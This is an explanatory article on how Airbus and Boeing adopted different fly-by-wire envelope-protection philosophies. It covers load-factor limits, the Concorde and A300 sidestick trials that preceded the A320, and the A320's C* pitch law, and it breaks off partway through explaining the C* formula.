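# How Airbus and Boeing came to different flight control philosophies, from the A320 to the 777

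## Fly-by-wire, flight limits and the question of override

Airbus put computers between the pilot and the control surfaces of the A320, which entered airline service in 1988, and Boeing did the same with the 777 in 1995. On both aircraft, the computers receive the speed, attitude and load and help keep the aircraft within safe limits. In normal operation, an A320 stays at the limit however far the pilot moves the stick, whereas the controls of a 777 grow heavier near the limit but let a pilot who pushes hard enough go past it. Pilots and engineers have argued about this difference ever since.

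### From cables to computers

In a typical jet airliner of the 1960s, a pilot who pulled back on the control column moved a steel cable that ran over pulleys to the tail and opened a hydraulic valve. Fluid under pressure then drove a piston that raised the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tailplane that pitch the nose up or down. The wheel on the column worked the ailerons, near the wingtips, which roll the aircraft, and the pedals worked the rudder. On smaller and older types, the cable moved the surface itself, so the pilot felt the air pushing back through the column. Hydraulic power removed that feel, so designers added springs and similar devices to imitate it.

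With this kind of linkage, moving the column a given amount moves the elevator a roughly fixed amount, and the pilot has to judge how the aircraft will respond, which varies a good deal. ICAO's *Airplane Upset Prevention and Recovery Training Aid* (2017), which the UN agency wrote with Airbus, Boeing and other manufacturers, notes that at the same airspeed the same elevator deflection pitches the nose faster at 35,000 feet than at 5,000, because thin air damps the motion less.

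A cable also does not compare the pilot's command with what the wing can bear. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in an online reference on aviation safety, slightly overstates the point in saying that nothing in the older aircraft prevents a stall, an overspeed or an excessive bank. Some of them had a stick pusher, which shoves the control column forward near the stall, and many had a stick shaker, which rattles the column as a warning. But these were separate devices that dealt only with the stall.

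Fly-by-wire replaces the control cable with an electrical signal. Sensors measure how far the pilot has moved the stick or column. A flight control computer combines that signal with airspeed, altitude, attitude and flap position, works out where each surface should go, and sends the order to the actuators, which still use hydraulic power to move the surfaces. Engineers call the rule that turns the pilot's input into surface movement the control law, and they can design it as they choose. On an Airbus in flight, according to SKYbrary, moving the sidestick fore and aft commands a load factor rather than an elevator angle. The load factor is proportional to how far the stick has moved, regardless of speed. The computer can check the result against a limit as one more step in the calculation.

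Both companies planned for wires and computers to fail. An Airbus drops from Normal Law to Alternate Law and then to Direct Law, losing protections as it does. A 777 drops from Normal mode to Secondary and then to Direct, and loses its envelope protection at the first step. The disagreement over whether pilots should be able to override flight limits therefore concerns aircraft whose systems are working.

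### The flight envelope

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speed, load factor, angle of attack and attitude within which its designers mean it to fly. Some of its limits are aerodynamic, and others depend on the strength of the structure.

Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical angle. Beyond that, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, lift falls, and the wing has stalled. ICAO stresses that only the angle matters, so a wing can stall at any airspeed and in any attitude. Pilots still speak of a stalling speed because a slower aircraft needs a larger angle to produce the same lift, and below some speed it would need more than the critical angle.

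Load factor, written *n*, is lift divided by weight, and pilots express it in g. In steady level flight it is 1 g. In a pull-up the wing makes more lift than the aircraft weighs, so *n* exceeds 1 and everyone on board feels heavier.

At a fixed angle of attack, lift grows with the square of the speed, so a wing that must carry *n* times the weight stalls at √*n* times its normal stalling speed. An airliner that stalls at 130 knots in level flight with its flaps in will stall at 130 × √2.5, or about 206 knots, at 2.5 g. Below 206 knots, a pilot who pulls too hard will stall the wing before the load reaches 2.5 g. Above 206 knots, the wing can produce more than 2.5 g without stalling, so a hard pull puts the structure at risk instead.

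Overspeed is flight above the maximum operating speed, which designers state in knots at lower altitudes and as a Mach number, a fraction of the speed of sound, higher up. The structure has a margin here as well. The strength rules of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set out and explained in its *Certification of Transport Airplane Structure* (1999), require a design dive speed well above the design cruising speed. One way to find the margin is to assume that an upset at cruising speed puts the aircraft on a path 7.5° below its original one for 20 seconds, and that it then pulls up at 1.5 g.

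### Limit load and the safety factor

The load factor rules start from limit load, the greatest load that the designers expect the aircraft to meet in service. The minimum for manoeuvres is 2.1 + 24,000/(W + 10,000), where W is the maximum design take-off weight in pounds, but it may not be below 2.5 g and need not be above 3.8 g. The formula gives exactly 2.5 at 50,000 pounds and 2.25 at 150,000 pounds, so the familiar 2.5 g minimum applies to every aircraft heavier than 50,000 pounds. With the flaps out the minimum is 2.0 g, and for negative loads, which push the wings down, it is −1 g up to cruising speed.

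Designers then multiply limit load by a safety factor of 1.5 to get ultimate load, which for manoeuvres is 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 g. The FAA's *Strength and deformation* (2010) sets a different requirement for each load. At limit load the structure must show no harmful permanent deformation. At ultimate load it must hold for at least three seconds without failure, though it may bend permanently. No airliner should exceed 2.5 g in normal service, but a sound one should survive brief loads between 2.5 g and 3.75 g, perhaps with damage. Much of the argument about override concerns whether a pilot in an emergency should be able to use this range.

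The same rules let a maker use load factors below the minimum if the aircraft has features that make it impossible to exceed them in flight. This wording dates from 1970 at the latest, years before Airbus launched the A320. A limit that the pilot can override could not meet this condition, so the rules already offered a possible saving in structure to makers who used a hard limit. The A320's limit with flaps in is 2.5 g, which is no lower than the minimum and so does not use this allowance. The allowance alone cannot explain Airbus's choice.

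### Bank and load factor

Airliners meet raised load factors most often in turns. When an aircraft banks, its lift tilts with the wings, and only the vertical part of that lift holds the aircraft up. If the bank angle is φ, the vertical part is L cos φ. For the aircraft to stay level this must equal the weight:

L cos φ = W, and therefore *n* = L/W = 1/cos φ.

The result does not depend on the aircraft's speed or size. The table also lists the stalling speed of the 130-knot airliner from the example above.

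| Bank angle | cos φ | Load factor in a level turn | Stalling speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.000 | 1.00 g | 130 knots |
| 35° | 0.819 | 1.22 g | 144 knots |
| 60° | 0.500 | 2.00 g | 184 knots |
| 67° | 0.391 | 2.56 g | 208 knots |
| 80° | 0.174 | 5.76 g | 312 knots |

The load rises slowly at first, but *Load Factors in Steep Turns*, a training text for pilots, describes it as climbing "at a terrific rate" once the bank has passed 45° or 50°. At 35°, where the 777 begins to resist further bank, a level turn requires only 1.22 g, far from any structural limit. At 67°, the steepest bank that full sidestick can produce on an Airbus in Normal Law, it requires 2.56 g, almost exactly limit load, which a level turn reaches at 66.4°.

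### Hard limits and soft limits

A hard limit is one the pilot cannot exceed with the flight controls while the normal control law is working. At a soft limit, the system warns the pilot and resists, usually by making the controls heavier, but the pilot can still exceed the limit.

Suppose a pilot wants 70° of bank to avoid another aircraft. In an Airbus, pushing the sidestick fully to one side rolls the aircraft to 67° and no further. The bank stays at 67° while the pilot holds the stick over and returns to 33° when the pilot lets go. In a 777, the pilot turns the wheel, and past a set bank angle the flight control system uses motors to push it back. The force is a warning that the aircraft is leaving its normal range. A pilot who overcomes it keeps rolling, because Boeing's principle, as SKYbrary summarizes it, is that the ability to leave the envelope "is not precluded".

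A level turn at 70° of bank takes 2.92 g. This is above limit load but below ultimate load, so a structure that meets the rules should hold together for a short time. At 74.5° a level turn would need the full 3.75 g. The soft limit thus gives the pilot a few more degrees of bank, but it also allows steeper banks than that.

Neither kind of limit can stop a gust from raising the load factor, whatever the pilot does. The rules treat gusts as a separate case that the structure must withstand.

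### The aircraft in order

Electrical signalling reached airliners well before hard limits did, as the dates show.

| Aircraft | Launch | First flight | Airline service | Place in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde | 1962 | 1969 | 1976 | Analogue electrical signalling of the main controls, with mechanical backup |
| Airbus A300 | 1969 | 1972 | 1974 | Conventional mechanical and hydraulic controls |
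| Airbus A310 | 1978 | 1982 | 1983 | Electrical signalling of secondary controls |
| Airbus A320 | 1984 | 1987 | 1988 | Digital fly-by-wire, sidesticks, hard limits |
| Boeing 777 | 1990 | 1994 | 1995 | Digital fly-by-wire, control columns, soft limits |
| Boeing 787 | 2004 | 2009 | 2011 | Boeing's next new fly-by-wire design |
| Airbus A350 | 2006 | 2013 | 2015 | Airbus's contemporary of the 787 |

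The A310 and the later A300-600 used electrical signalling for their secondary controls, surfaces such as flaps and spoilers that assist the elevators, ailerons and rudder. Airbus's company history presents this as the step the A320 built on. Airbus launched the A320 in March 1984 and rolled out the first one in Toulouse in February 1987.

The order of events makes it harder to attribute the disagreement to timing. When Boeing launched the 777 in 1990, the A320 had been carrying passengers for two years, so Boeing's engineers could study an airliner with hard limits in service. They had the same basic technology, computers able to stop a command at a limit, but used it to resist the pilot's commands instead of blocking them. Both makers were experienced and worked under broadly similar airworthiness rules, yet they disagreed on whether the pilot or the computer should have final authority.

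Both approaches rest on an assumption about how pilots will act near the edge of the flight envelope, where few have flown. ICAO notes that the check flight for a pilot's licence on a given type covers only a narrow band of the envelope, and that autopilots do much of the flying in the rest. This could justify either stopping the pilot at the limit or letting the pilot feel it.

The evidence on why Airbus and Boeing chose as they did is uneven. Design papers by their engineers state the limits and the reasons for them, but engineers tend to publish after a decision has been made, when they have a product to defend. Pilot consultation can show what pilots preferred, given the questions the company asked and the aircraft they already flew. Company histories and recollections come closest to explaining motive, but they appear latest and come from people with a stake in the story. An accident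 shows what one system did on one flight, but not what the other would have done. Simulator tests can compare both designs in the same manoeuvre, but usually with few pilots and in situations the experimenters picked. Later aircraft show whether each maker kept its rule when it could have dropped it. Flight trials reveal little about motive, but they establish what engineers had already flown, and with what result, before Airbus committed to the A320.

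## Flight trials before the A320: combat aircraft, Concorde and the A300

By the time Airbus launched the A320 in March 1984, engineers had already flown most of what went into its control system. Fighters had computers that kept the pilot away from dangerous angles of attack. Concorde, which had carried passengers since 1976, had electrically signalled controls, and its French manufacturer, Aérospatiale, had flown one Concorde with a sidestick and digital computers. Airbus had then invited pilots from a dozen airlines to try a sidestick on an A300. This was the only one of these programmes in which airline pilots tried the kind of limits the A320 would have.

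### Why fighters needed computers and limiters

An aircraft is naturally stable in pitch when its centre of gravity lies ahead of its neutral point, the point where extra lift acts when the angle of attack increases. If a gust raises the nose, the extra lift appears behind the centre of gravity and pushes the nose down again. The price is that the tail usually has to press down to keep the aircraft balanced. Take an aircraft of 100 tonnes whose wing lifts 1 metre behind the centre of gravity and whose tail sits 20 metres behind it. If the tail pushes down with a force T, the wing has to lift 100 + T, and the turning effects balance when

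(100 + T) × 1 = T × 20, so that T = 100/19 ≈ 5.3 tonnes.

The wing has to produce as much lift as if the aircraft weighed 105.3 tonnes, which adds drag. In a 5 g turn, all these forces are five times as large.

Moving the centre of gravity back reduces the load on the tail but makes the aircraft less stable, a trade engineers call relaxed stability. The aircraft's tendency to recover from a disturbance disappears once the centre of gravity reaches the neutral point, and behind that point a small disturbance grows instead of dying out. A pilot cannot react fast enough to hold a strongly unstable aircraft steady, so sensors measure its motion and a computer moves the tail many times a second to correct it.

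The designers of the American F-16, which first flew in 1974, made it somewhat unstable to improve its manoeuvrability. According to gordonroxburgh, CliveL and DozyWannabe (2011), in a discussion of Concorde on the pilots' web forum PPRuNe, the F-16 needs constant correction from its computers just to fly straight, while Airbus gave the A320 as much natural stability as any other airliner.

The French Mirage 2000, which first flew in 1978, had even more to gain from moving the centre of gravity back, because it has a delta wing and no tailplane. Elevons, hinged surfaces along the back of the wing, balance the aircraft instead. They sit much closer to the centre of gravity than a tailplane would, so they need a larger force for the same effect. When the centre of gravity is well forward, they have to deflect upwards, which reduces lift, but when it is far enough back, they deflect downwards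 and add lift. Concorde had the same layout, so this part of the fighter research applied to it directly.

By 1978 relaxed stability was a common subject among aeronautical engineers in NATO countries. *Technical Evaluation Report on the Flight Mechanics Panel Symposium* (Chalk, 1979) reviewed the 26 papers presented in Ottawa in September 1978 at a meeting of AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aerospace research. The fighter studies predicted much better sustained turning, lower weight and longer range from an unstable airframe, provided computers had full authority over the control surfaces.

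Such an aircraft must always have some tail movement in reserve, since the computer can stop the nose rising only by moving the tail further. Tests of a modified YF-16, the F-16's prototype, showed that with the surfaces on the wing's trailing edge deflected 15°, holding the aircraft steady above 24° angle of attack would have taken the tail's whole travel. Near the stall, the airflow may also separate unevenly from the two wings, so that the aircraft rolls or yaws without the pilot's command and perhaps enters a spin. Pilots call this a departure from controlled flight.

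A computer that already moves the tail can guard against both dangers by limiting the pilot's command. It compares the measured angle of attack and load factor with set maximum values and, as either comes close, reduces the nose-up command until the aircraft settles at the limit. The F-16 and the Mirage 2000 both have limiters of this kind. With them, a pilot in combat can pull the stick hard back without watching a gauge or leaving a margin, and so can turn harder and use more of the envelope. AGARD (1981) went further, seeing a real prospect that automatic prevention of departures and spins would allow controlled flight well beyond the normal stall.

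Even military engineers had not settled the case for limiters. D. Lean, who headed flight dynamics research at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, told the Ottawa meeting that limiting manoeuvres should reduce accidents but would raise cost and complexity. He also asked whether limiting manoeuvres would make a fighter more effective in combat, and thought nobody yet had the information to answer. Airbus could borrow the limiter from fighters but needed a different reason to fit one, because the A320's airframe was stable and there was little need to keep tail movement in reserve for the computer.

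The fighters also showed that a powerful control system could make an aircraft dangerous to fly. Chalk listed the YF-16, the YF-17, the Tornado and the Space Shuttle as recent aircraft whose handling had at first been unacceptable and dangerous. The typical fault was a pilot-induced oscillation. Filters and computers slightly delay the aircraft's response, the pilot corrects again before the first correction has taken effect, and the swings grow. The Tornado had this problem in pitch during landing. Its designers could later reproduce it in a ground simulator only by flying unrealistically, so anyone who wanted to put such a system in an airliner had good reason to test it in flight first.

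### French and British work that reached airliners

In 1957, British engineers flew electrical controls on an airliner's airframe, using a Tay Viscount, a jet-powered test version of the Vickers Viscount. According to *fly by wire control system*, an article on the units that moved Concorde's control surfaces, this was possibly the first fly-by-wire aircraft of any kind. Dowty Boulton Paul, which later designed and made the Concorde units, gained its experience on this aircraft. The firm also tested units with several parallel electrical channels, using majority voting to resolve differences between them.

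In France, the Mirage IV supersonic bomber served as a test aircraft for Concorde. Larrayadieu (2021), in *Mirage IV Concorde une filiation*, lists trials of air-data probes, supersonic flight profiles among civil traffic, and flight-control parts, such as potentiometers that measure how far a control surface has moved. The trials of flight-control parts lasted only a limited time.

Airliners needed a stricter standard of reliability than fighters, and Aérospatiale had proposed one ten years before the A320's launch. P. Lecomte, the technical director of its aircraft division, and M. Bossard, who headed flight controls at its Toulouse design office, set it out in 1974 in the opening paper of AGARD's *Impact of Active Control Technology on Airplane Design* (1975). For a transport aircraft, they wanted the probability of losing the whole flight control system to be no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour,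 and they set the same limit for a surface moving uncontrollably with catastrophic results. For a fighter whose crew could eject, they accepted a probability of total loss a hundred times higher, 10⁻⁷ per hour. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would suffer a total loss of control about once in 330 years.

Lecomte and Bossard expected certification to be hard. No fleet of aircraft with purely electrical controls existed yet, and they asked how anyone could be sure of having counted every significant combination of failures. The programme of the same meeting nevertheless included a paper by British researchers on a Hunter fighter they had converted to fly-by-wire, and one by Bossard and two colleagues on the design of an entirely electrical flying control system. Aérospatiale's flight control department was therefore working on an airliner without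 mechanical controls well before Airbus had a definite aircraft to use them in.

### Concorde's analogue controls

Concorde has six elevons, which control pitch and roll, and a rudder in two sections. When the pilot moved the control column, sensors turned its position into an electrical signal. According to Heritage Concorde's *Concorde Fly by wire system*, circuits amplified the signal and combined it with a second signal giving the surface's position, and a separate hydraulic unit moved each surface until it matched the command.

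Concorde's elevons moved in proportion to the stick, much as they would have with rods and cables, whereas the A320's stick commands a load factor.

The computing was analogue. Voltages stood for quantities such as control position, pitch rate and Mach number, and electronic circuits added, filtered or multiplied them. ChristiaanJ, an engineer who had worked on these systems, recalled that there was no software to rewrite, so he and his colleagues changed the behaviour of the controls by replacing resistors and capacitors and rewiring circuits. Complicated control laws with many conditions are awkward to build from fixed components, which mattered later.

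Concorde's engineers did use the electrical path to improve the handling. A system called autostabilisation measured unwanted motion in pitch, roll and yaw and sent small corrections straight to the surfaces, without moving the pilot's column. On the same forum as M2dude and ChristiaanJ (2010), a Concorde pilot who wrote as EXWOK described flying without it on test flights. He wrote that at low supersonic speeds the pilot had to take great care to keep the bank angle sensible. He also wrote that the aircraft was effectively unstable in pitch at approach speeds, so that soon after a pull on the column the elevons moved the opposite way to stop the nose rising further. Pilots could fly Concorde without autostabilisation, but they much preferred to have it.

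The electrical signals had two channels, Blue and Green. If Blue failed, the affected group of surfaces switched to Green, and if Green failed too, it switched to mechanical signalling through rods and cables. These moved all the time but normally had no effect, because a clutch disconnected them at the hydraulic units. The backup replaced only the signals, so the pilot still had no control without hydraulic pressure. Accounts differ slightly on how often crews needed the mechanical backup. Heritage Concorde states that it was never used in service, whereas M2dude, who drew on British Airways experience, remembered rare faults that briefly put a single group of surfaces into mechanical signalling. He could not recall all three groups doing so together. ChristiaanJ attributed the rods and cables to doubts at the time that electrical systems could replace them.

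In M2dude's words, Concorde had "little or no envelope protection" except at extreme angles of attack. According to Heritage Concorde, the protection at those angles first gently opposed the pilot's pull on the column, then shook the column with a loud rattle, and then rocked it violently. If the pilot persisted, it put all the elevons down to reduce the angle of attack. A separate circuit centred the outboard elevons when Concorde flew substantially above its design speed, because deflecting them at such speeds could have twisted the wing and reversed their effect.

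The early stages of this protection amount to a soft limit. The last stage is firmer, and nothing in Heritage Concorde's description suggests that the pilot could override it. The autopilot also moved the pilot's column, through hydraulic jacks, much as electric motors do on the 777. M2dude found it strange that Concorde's controls were in this respect mechanically closer to the 777 than to the Airbus types. The engineers who went on from Concorde to the A320 already knew a system that warned the pilot through the column, so they had an alternative to the hard limit.

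### The Concorde sidestick trials

For the sidestick trials, Aérospatiale used Concorde 201, registered F-WTSB, a production-series aircraft kept for testing. Some histories date the trials to 1978, but gordonroxburgh gave 1977 and credited the magazine *Flight International*. A. Cazenave and J. Irvoas of Aérospatiale presented simulator and flight results at the Ottawa meeting in September 1978, so the flights must have taken place before then.

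The title of their paper describes a fly-by-wire system for "longitudinal relaxed stability applied to Concorde". The main purpose was to fly with the centre of gravity further back, as the fighter designers wanted to do. CliveL, an engineer on the British side of the Concorde programme, explained in the 2011 discussion that this would improve the climb after take-off. It required artificial stability, which would have been difficult to provide with a purely analogue system, so the engineers used a digital one. The sidestick was a separate experiment, and he suspected that the French government had seen a chance to get two for the price of one.

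The fullest account of the trials is a later forum post in which CliveL summarised a French paper on them, very probably the one by Cazenave and Irvoas. He warned that his French was rusty and that he might have made mistakes. Chalk, who reviewed the paper Cazenave and Irvoas gave in Ottawa, independently confirms the sidestick, the signals the control law used and a problem on the ground run. The counts, forces and centre-of-gravity figures that follow depend on CliveL's reading of the paper.

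The work began with about 30 simulator sessions, which the engineers used to choose the basic control law and to match the sidestick's movement to the force needed to move it. They tested one pitch law that used only pitch rate, the speed at which the nose rotates, and a C* law that combined pitch rate with load factor. The pilots preferred C*, which later became the basis of the A320's pitch law. Their choice concerned only how the aircraft should respond to the stick within the normal envelope, not what should happen when the pilot asked for more than the aircraft could safely give.

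Crews then made 8 flights totalling 10 hours. Most of the testing was at low speed, where the engineers expected both the largest gains and the worst problems, but the aircraft also reached Mach 2.04. Digital computers and the sidestick replaced the Blue channel for the elevons. The engineers kept the Green channel as a safety backup, along with the normal rudder control and the mechanical backup. Separate teams wrote the software for the two computers, so that one programming mistake would be less likely to affect both. CliveL saw this arrangement as the beginning of the A320's design.

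The stick forces changed more than anything else. CliveL gives them in decanewtons (daN), each roughly the weight of a kilogram. Each extra g took about 7 daN at nearly every speed with the sidestick, and between 20 and 40 daN, depending on speed, with the standard Concorde's column. If the force increases linearly with g, the totals compare as follows.

| Load factor in a pull-up | Sidestick on Concorde 201 | Column on the standard Concorde |
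|---|---|---|
| 1.5 g | 3.5 daN | 10 to 20 daN |
| 2 g | 7 daN | 20 to 40 daN |
| 2.5 g | 10.5 daN | 30 to 60 daN |

CliveL cautioned that one figure is for a sidestick and the other for a column, which the pilot can pull with both hands. The sidestick's force hardly varied with speed, so pilots did not have to relearn the feel of the aircraft as it accelerated. They could also reach 2.5 g, the usual limit load of an airliner, with a pull of about 10 kilograms. A light sidestick does much less than a heavy column to discourage a pilot from overloading the structure. This gave designers a reason to put that protection in the computers, although neither Chalk nor CliveL reported that anyone drew that conclusion from the trials.

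For the stability work, the crews flew at about Mach 0.4 with the centre of gravity as far back as 56% of a reference length of the wing, measured from the front. M2dude gave the normal position for take-off as 53.5% and the maximum as 54%, so the trials went about two points beyond what airline crews used. The engineers disregarded the position of the landing gear, which would have limited how far back the centre of gravity could be on a real take-off. They predicted a weight saving of about half a tonne as well as less drag. CliveL said the engineers were interested in the take-off climb and not in the cruise, correcting another participant in the forum discussion who remembered talk of cutting subsonic drag by 10 to 15%.

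The trials also exposed faults. According to Chalk, the first version of the pitch law included an integrator, a term that adds up the difference over time between the response the pilot requests and the response the sensors measure, and keeps moving the elevons until the difference is gone. This behaved badly in the flare, when the pilot raises the nose just before touchdown, and handling improved when engineers removed the integrator. On the ground, the sensors picked up bending of Concorde's long fuselage, and the computers reacted as though the aircraft were pitching, which increased the bending. Engineers fixed this by changing the strength of the computers' response while the aircraft was on its wheels. CliveL, too, singled out sensitivity to structural vibration on the ground run, and added that the problem was not unique to Concorde.

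The pilots had no difficulty flying with the left hand, but the engineers concluded that a sidestick needs to move visibly under the hand and not just sense pressure. According to CliveL's summary, the pilots viewed the aircraft very favourably. They found it somewhat easier to fly than the standard Concorde, which they already liked, and could position it more precisely. At the round table in Ottawa, H. A. Mooij of the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR also judged that the fly-by-wire Concorde had no fundamental handling problems.

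It is less clear whether the trials included envelope protection. M2dude wrote in 2010 that Concorde 201 had it. CliveL, who described himself as only on the fringes of the work, thought the engineers were looking at rate control but probably not at every protection. His later summary of the paper mentions no limits, and neither does Chalk's review. On balance, the trials showed how a sidestick and a C* law handled but did not provide a case for hard limits. CliveL also cited a colleague's letter saying that the engineer most responsible for Concorde's original system, who later ran the Airbus work, regarded these experiments as the key to the A320's success. The remark is third-hand, but it is consistent with the technical resemblance between the experimental system and the A320's.

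### The BAC 1-11 and Boeing's position in 1978

British Aerospace was testing its own fly-by-wire laws at about the same time on a BAC 1-11, a short-haul twin-jet that it used as a flying test bed. What is known of these trials comes from a passing recollection by CliveL, who wrote in 2011 that British and French engineers had discussed the merits of their respective laws. He made it plain that the French had won the argument. He could not remember how his own company had fitted fly-by-wire to the aircraft, and he did not describe the British laws, so it is unclear whether the two sides disagreed about limits or only about how the aircraft should respond to the stick.

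Boeing was more cautious about control systems of this kind. At Ottawa someone asked why its new 767 would not use active controls, which move the surfaces automatically to stabilise the aircraft or reduce the loads on its structure. Chalk reported the answer that Boeing had concentrated on noise and fuel economy. A study for the 747 had found that using the controls to relieve wing loads would take much more design work and produce a very restricted solution. Boeing preferred to build a wing, test it to destruction and then strengthen it, which left room for heavier versions with more powerful engines. None of these reasons concerned the pilot's authority.

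Mooij raised a similar doubt about all subsonic airliners. He estimated that the ratio of lift to drag could improve by 3 to 5%, and he was not sure that this would justify the system. Airbus kept the A320 naturally stable, giving up the benefit that had been the main purpose of the Concorde trials. It carried over the sidestick, the C* law and the digital computers, but had to justify them on other grounds, such as easier handling and safety.

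### The A300 test aircraft

From 1983 Airbus tested the A320's controls on a modified A300, its larger, conventionally controlled airliner. Bernard Ziegler, who had promoted fly-by-wire inside Airbus and later became its head of engineering, told FlightGlobal after he retired that engineers had fitted a sidestick at the left-hand seat and a computer system that gave the A300 the flight control laws and envelope protection that the A320 would have.

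With these laws, the pilot could release the sidestick to its centre and the aircraft would hold a 1 g flight path, without trim adjustments when the speed or engine power changed. Ziegler used to compare this to a coach and horses. The coachman tells the horses to start, they follow the road by themselves, and he needs the reins again only when there is a choice to make.

The A300 trials went beyond Concorde's by testing the protection as well. Gordon Corps, a British test pilot, was central to this work. According to CliveL in the Concorde discussion, Corps moved to Toulouse after Concorde's certification and did most of the development flying that led to the A320's system. *Airbus A320 Side Stick and Fly By Wire* (Corps, 1986) illustrates the protection working in flight on a test A300 with the A320's control laws. This is good evidence that hard limits worked on a large aircraft before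 the first A320 flew in 1987. It is less clear which limits the visiting airline pilots tried, because Ziegler spoke of the protection as a whole and did not separate the limits on angle of attack, load factor, bank and speed. The A320 was still years from its first flight, so its designers also had time to change the settings after these pilots' flights.

Australian Aviation's *Airbus Industrie Set To Broaden Market Base With A320 Airliner*, an article from the time of the A320's launch in 1984, reports that 48 pilots from 12 major airlines and five regulatory authorities had tested the sidestick and its fly-by-wire system satisfactorily over 75 flight hours. These flights match the A300 programme in which Ziegler recalled airline pilots trying the system. Airbus thus knew what the pilots thought before it formally committed to the A320. Encouraged by the A300 tests, engineers chose an electrical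 system for the A320, with mechanical backup for the rudder and the horizontal tailplane.

Ziegler claimed that the airlines' pilots liked the system without exception. He was recalling the trials more than ten years later and had promoted the idea himself. He was also an unusually firm believer in automation. In the same interview he noted that some airlines told pilots to obey the ground-proximity warning and pull up even if they could see there was no danger, and asked why the aircraft should not then pull up by itself. His memory may be accurate, but a record of individual pilots' comments would be stronger evidence.

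Airbus had asked the airlines what aircraft they wanted, but according to FlightGlobal it had to take the idea of the new control system to them. The visiting pilots were judging a design that Airbus already favoured, in an aircraft it had prepared, and the airline pilots' employers were possible customers. The pilots from the five authorities had more reason to look for faults, because their organisations would have to decide whether such an aircraft was fit for service. Their "satisfactory" verdict is probably more useful, but the published figure combines their responses with those of the airline pilots.

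Flying time was also short. If one visitor flew at a time, 75 hours among 48 pilots gave each a little over an hour and a half on average. That is enough to learn whether a pilot trained on a control column can manoeuvre and land a large aircraft with a sidestick, and whether the handling has any obvious fault of the kind that troubled the Tornado, but far too little to encounter rare situations. If a limit got in the way of a pilot in an emergency once in every 1,000 flight hours, which would be alarmingly often, the chance of seeing even one such case in 75 hours would be 1 − e^(−0.075), or about 7%. With only one sidestick on board, the trials also could not show how two pilots would manage with one each.

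Ziegler described only one set of limits, the A320's own. A pilot who enjoyed flying up to a firm limit on the A300 might have been just as content with one he could override with a hard push, and might still have strongly preferred one of them after trying both. To find out, Airbus would have had to programme the same aircraft both ways and have each pilot fly a manoeuvre where the difference would matter, such as avoiding terrain or a collision.

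## How the A320's designers set its limits

The A320's designers had the pilot use the sidestick to request a manoeuvre, and they limited what the pilot could request. Because the airframe was stable, they could have copied Concorde and sent the pilot's movements to the control surfaces more or less unchanged.

The A320's designers published most of their reasoning after the aircraft was in service. Corps, however, described the control laws and protections in October 1986, before the first A320 had flown and some 20 months before one crashed at Habsheim. He wrote of protection systems that would keep the flight path within safe limits, so Airbus had settled on the principle before the crash.

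### A stable aircraft with a mechanical backup

A centre of gravity further back would have saved some drag at the cost of natural stability. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) reports that engineers at Aérospatiale, which designed the A320's flight controls, estimated that moving it back beyond a certain point would bring no significant gain for the Airbus family. The paper does not give that point or the size of the gain, but its conclusion agrees with Mooij's doubts at Ottawa about active controls on subsonic airliners.

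The A320 is steady without computers, so its engineers were able to give it a mechanical backup. Five computers control the aircraft, and any one of them is enough to fly it safely. If all five stop, mechanical links still connect the cockpit to the rudder and to the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface that carries the elevators. The pilot then pitches the aircraft with the trim wheel and turns it with the pedals, which works because yawing an airliner also makes it roll. The ailerons have no mechanical links because moving them by hand would have taken more force than a sidestick allows.

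According to Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris's slides for fellow engineers, *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (2005), the backup keeps the aircraft flying while the crew restore the computers. They thought a total failure so unlikely that they did not count the backup towards certification. Engineers may tidy their reasons in later papers, but every A320 has the backup, which would be little use on an aircraft as unstable as the F-16. This shows that the airframe did not force the designers to adopt hard limits.

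### How a stick movement becomes a load factor

When the pilot of an A320 in level flight pulls the sidestick partway back, sensors measure the stick's position and the computers translate it into a demand for a load factor, say 1.2 g. The computers compare this demand with the load factor that the accelerometers measure, which is still 1 g, and raise the elevators. The nose rises, the angle of attack and the lift increase, and the load factor climbs. The computers keep adjusting the elevators until the measured load factor matches the demand. If the pilot holds the stick there, the aircraft keeps curving upwards at 1.2 g.

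Strothteicher and Fezans (2026), in *Combined Design of Gain-Scheduled C-star and Maneuver Load Alleviation Laws*, set out this kind of calculation for a research design at the German aerospace centre DLR. They take its structure from a paper on the A320 that Favre published in 1994 and from later Airbus work, and they found the same structure in Airbus papers spanning 19 years. It has several parts:

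- A direct path sends the pilot's command straight to the elevators, so that the aircraft responds quickly.
- An integrator, the kind of term that gave trouble in Concorde's landing flare, removes any difference that remains between the demanded and the measured load factor.
- Further signals, based on how fast the nose is rotating and on the load factor itself, damp the motion and stop it from overshooting.

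The gains in the DLR design, which set how strongly each part acts, are its authors' own and not Airbus's.

Holding an elevator up for a long time adds drag and leaves less movement for the next pull. A separate function therefore slowly moves the horizontal stabiliser until the elevators can return to neutral. On other airliners the pilot does this by trimming, but an A320 pilot does not trim in normal flight.

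Moving the stick sideways works similarly, except that the pilot demands a roll rate. The further the stick moves, the faster the aircraft rolls. The computers move the ailerons, spoilers and rudder together to produce the roll without unwanted sideslip. When the stick returns to the centre, the demanded roll rate is zero, so the aircraft stops rolling and holds its bank. Briere and colleagues compare the arrangement to an autopilot, in which the computers carry out objectives that the pilot sets.

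The A320's computer receives the pilot's stick command as a load factor, so the designers could set the load factor limit simply by making full back stick command 2.5 g. With cable controls, full back stick gives full elevator, and the resulting load depends on the speed.

### The C* formula

Load factor alone is a poor guide to what a pilot notices at low speed. Strothteicher and Fezans explain that at high speed a small change in angle of attack produces a large change in load factor, which the pilot feels at once. At low speed the possible change is smaller, and pilots rely more on the rate at which the nose moves. C* (pronounced "C-star") combines the two:

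C* = Δ*n* + (V_co / g) × *q*

Here Δ*n* is the change in load factor from 1 g, measured at the pilot's seat, *q* is the pitch rate in radians per second, and g is 9.81 m/s². V_co is the crossover speed, about 122 m/s or 237 knots, at which the two terms are equal in a steady manoeuvre.

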